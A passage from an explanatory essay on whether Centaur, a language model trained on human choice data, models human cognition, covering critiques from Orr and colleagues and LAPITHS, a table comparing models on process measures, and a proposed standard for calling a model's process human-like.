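3. So its success at predicting people does not support any particular theory of the mind.

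For example, no serious theory is compatible with people remembering long lists better than short ones. But if the training data had shown this, Centaur would presumably have learned to predict it. This argument works against treating Centaur as a theory, but it is weaker against using Centaur to find one, as in the product ratings example.

Orr and colleagues also question the results on timing and the brain. Some of the training text includes response times in milliseconds, and Centaur can predict these numbers as it predicts any other token. Pylyshyn's objection to a program that prints response times applies here, because the numbers do not come from how long the work took. The result about uncertainty is a little stronger because it uses something Centaur computes in making its choice, but this does not measure how long Centaur takes either. For the brain results, the researchers fitted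 a separate formula for each person and brain region. Orr and colleagues suggest that Centaur's activations and people's brains may both simply carry information about the task.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe the ascription fallacy, the common mistake of applying a theory that explains people's behaviour to a machine because the machine behaves in the same way. Their framework, LAPITHS, rates a system on how closely its structure resembles the mind's, how general it is and how well its performance matches people's. They report results that bear on Centaur, a language model trained on human choices. Other language models that had only looked up a description of a task about spaceships and carpets predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and models without Centaur's training also matched brain activity well. If so, neither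 result shows that Centaur learned anything special from human choices.

Some of Centaur's behaviour is not human-like. According to Science (2025), critics point out that it can recall far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. Most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once. That limit is important evidence about human memory, and a model of how people think should have a similar one.

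Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to these criticisms. But two of them, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, were also among the researchers who compared people and models on 30 tasks, and in that study they tested Centaur on three tasks that could be written as text. For each process measure, they divided the difference between the average person and the average model run by the typical spread. The table gives the average over the measures for each task, and 0 means no difference:

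| | Uncovering tiles before a decision | Choosing between risky decks | Finding a sorting rule that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 |

Centaur was the closest to people overall, which is some evidence that it learned more than how to predict the next choice from the previous ones. But the results varied widely by task. GPT-5 was close to people on the first task and far from them on the other two, and Claude was closer than Centaur on the third. A single score for how human-like a model is would hide these differences.

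### Human-like at a stated grain

How close to people would a model have to be? Rmus and colleagues also used a measure called energy distance, which takes into account how much people differ from one another:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between a person and a model run) − (average distance between two people) − (average distance between two model runs)

The energy distance is zero only if the model's runs vary in exactly the way people do. That is a reasonable standard for imitating a population, but an individual person would fail it. On a measure that follows a normal curve, a person who scored exactly average every time would have an energy distance of about 0.47 from everyone else.

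A better standard is to count a model's process as human-like if the model differs from people who use that process no more than those people differ from one another. This requires stating the level of detail at which they are compared, using measures on which other processes would give different results, and testing a model that was not simply trained to match those measures.

Suppose someone claims that a model adds the way children learn to at school, working from right to left and carrying when a column reaches ten. This claim covers both a solver that remembers that 8 + 7 is 15 and one that counts up to it. If the claim is true, the model should need more work for each carry, but swapping the two numbers should not add any work. If the model sometimes fails to carry, it should give 75 for 38 + 47 instead of 85.

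Because a trace can describe a method the network did not use, researchers should also look for activations that represent the carried 1. If removing them made the model answer 75, and similar changes had the expected effect on other sums, that would be good evidence that the model adds by carrying. Timing and errors alone would be weaker evidence, although psychologists often have only those when they study people.

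Whether Centaur's process is human-like depends on the level of detail. At a coarse level, its responses to wins and losses may be human-like, at least in the gambling task. But it can recall far more digits than people can, so its process is not human-like at any level of detail that includes the limits of human memory.
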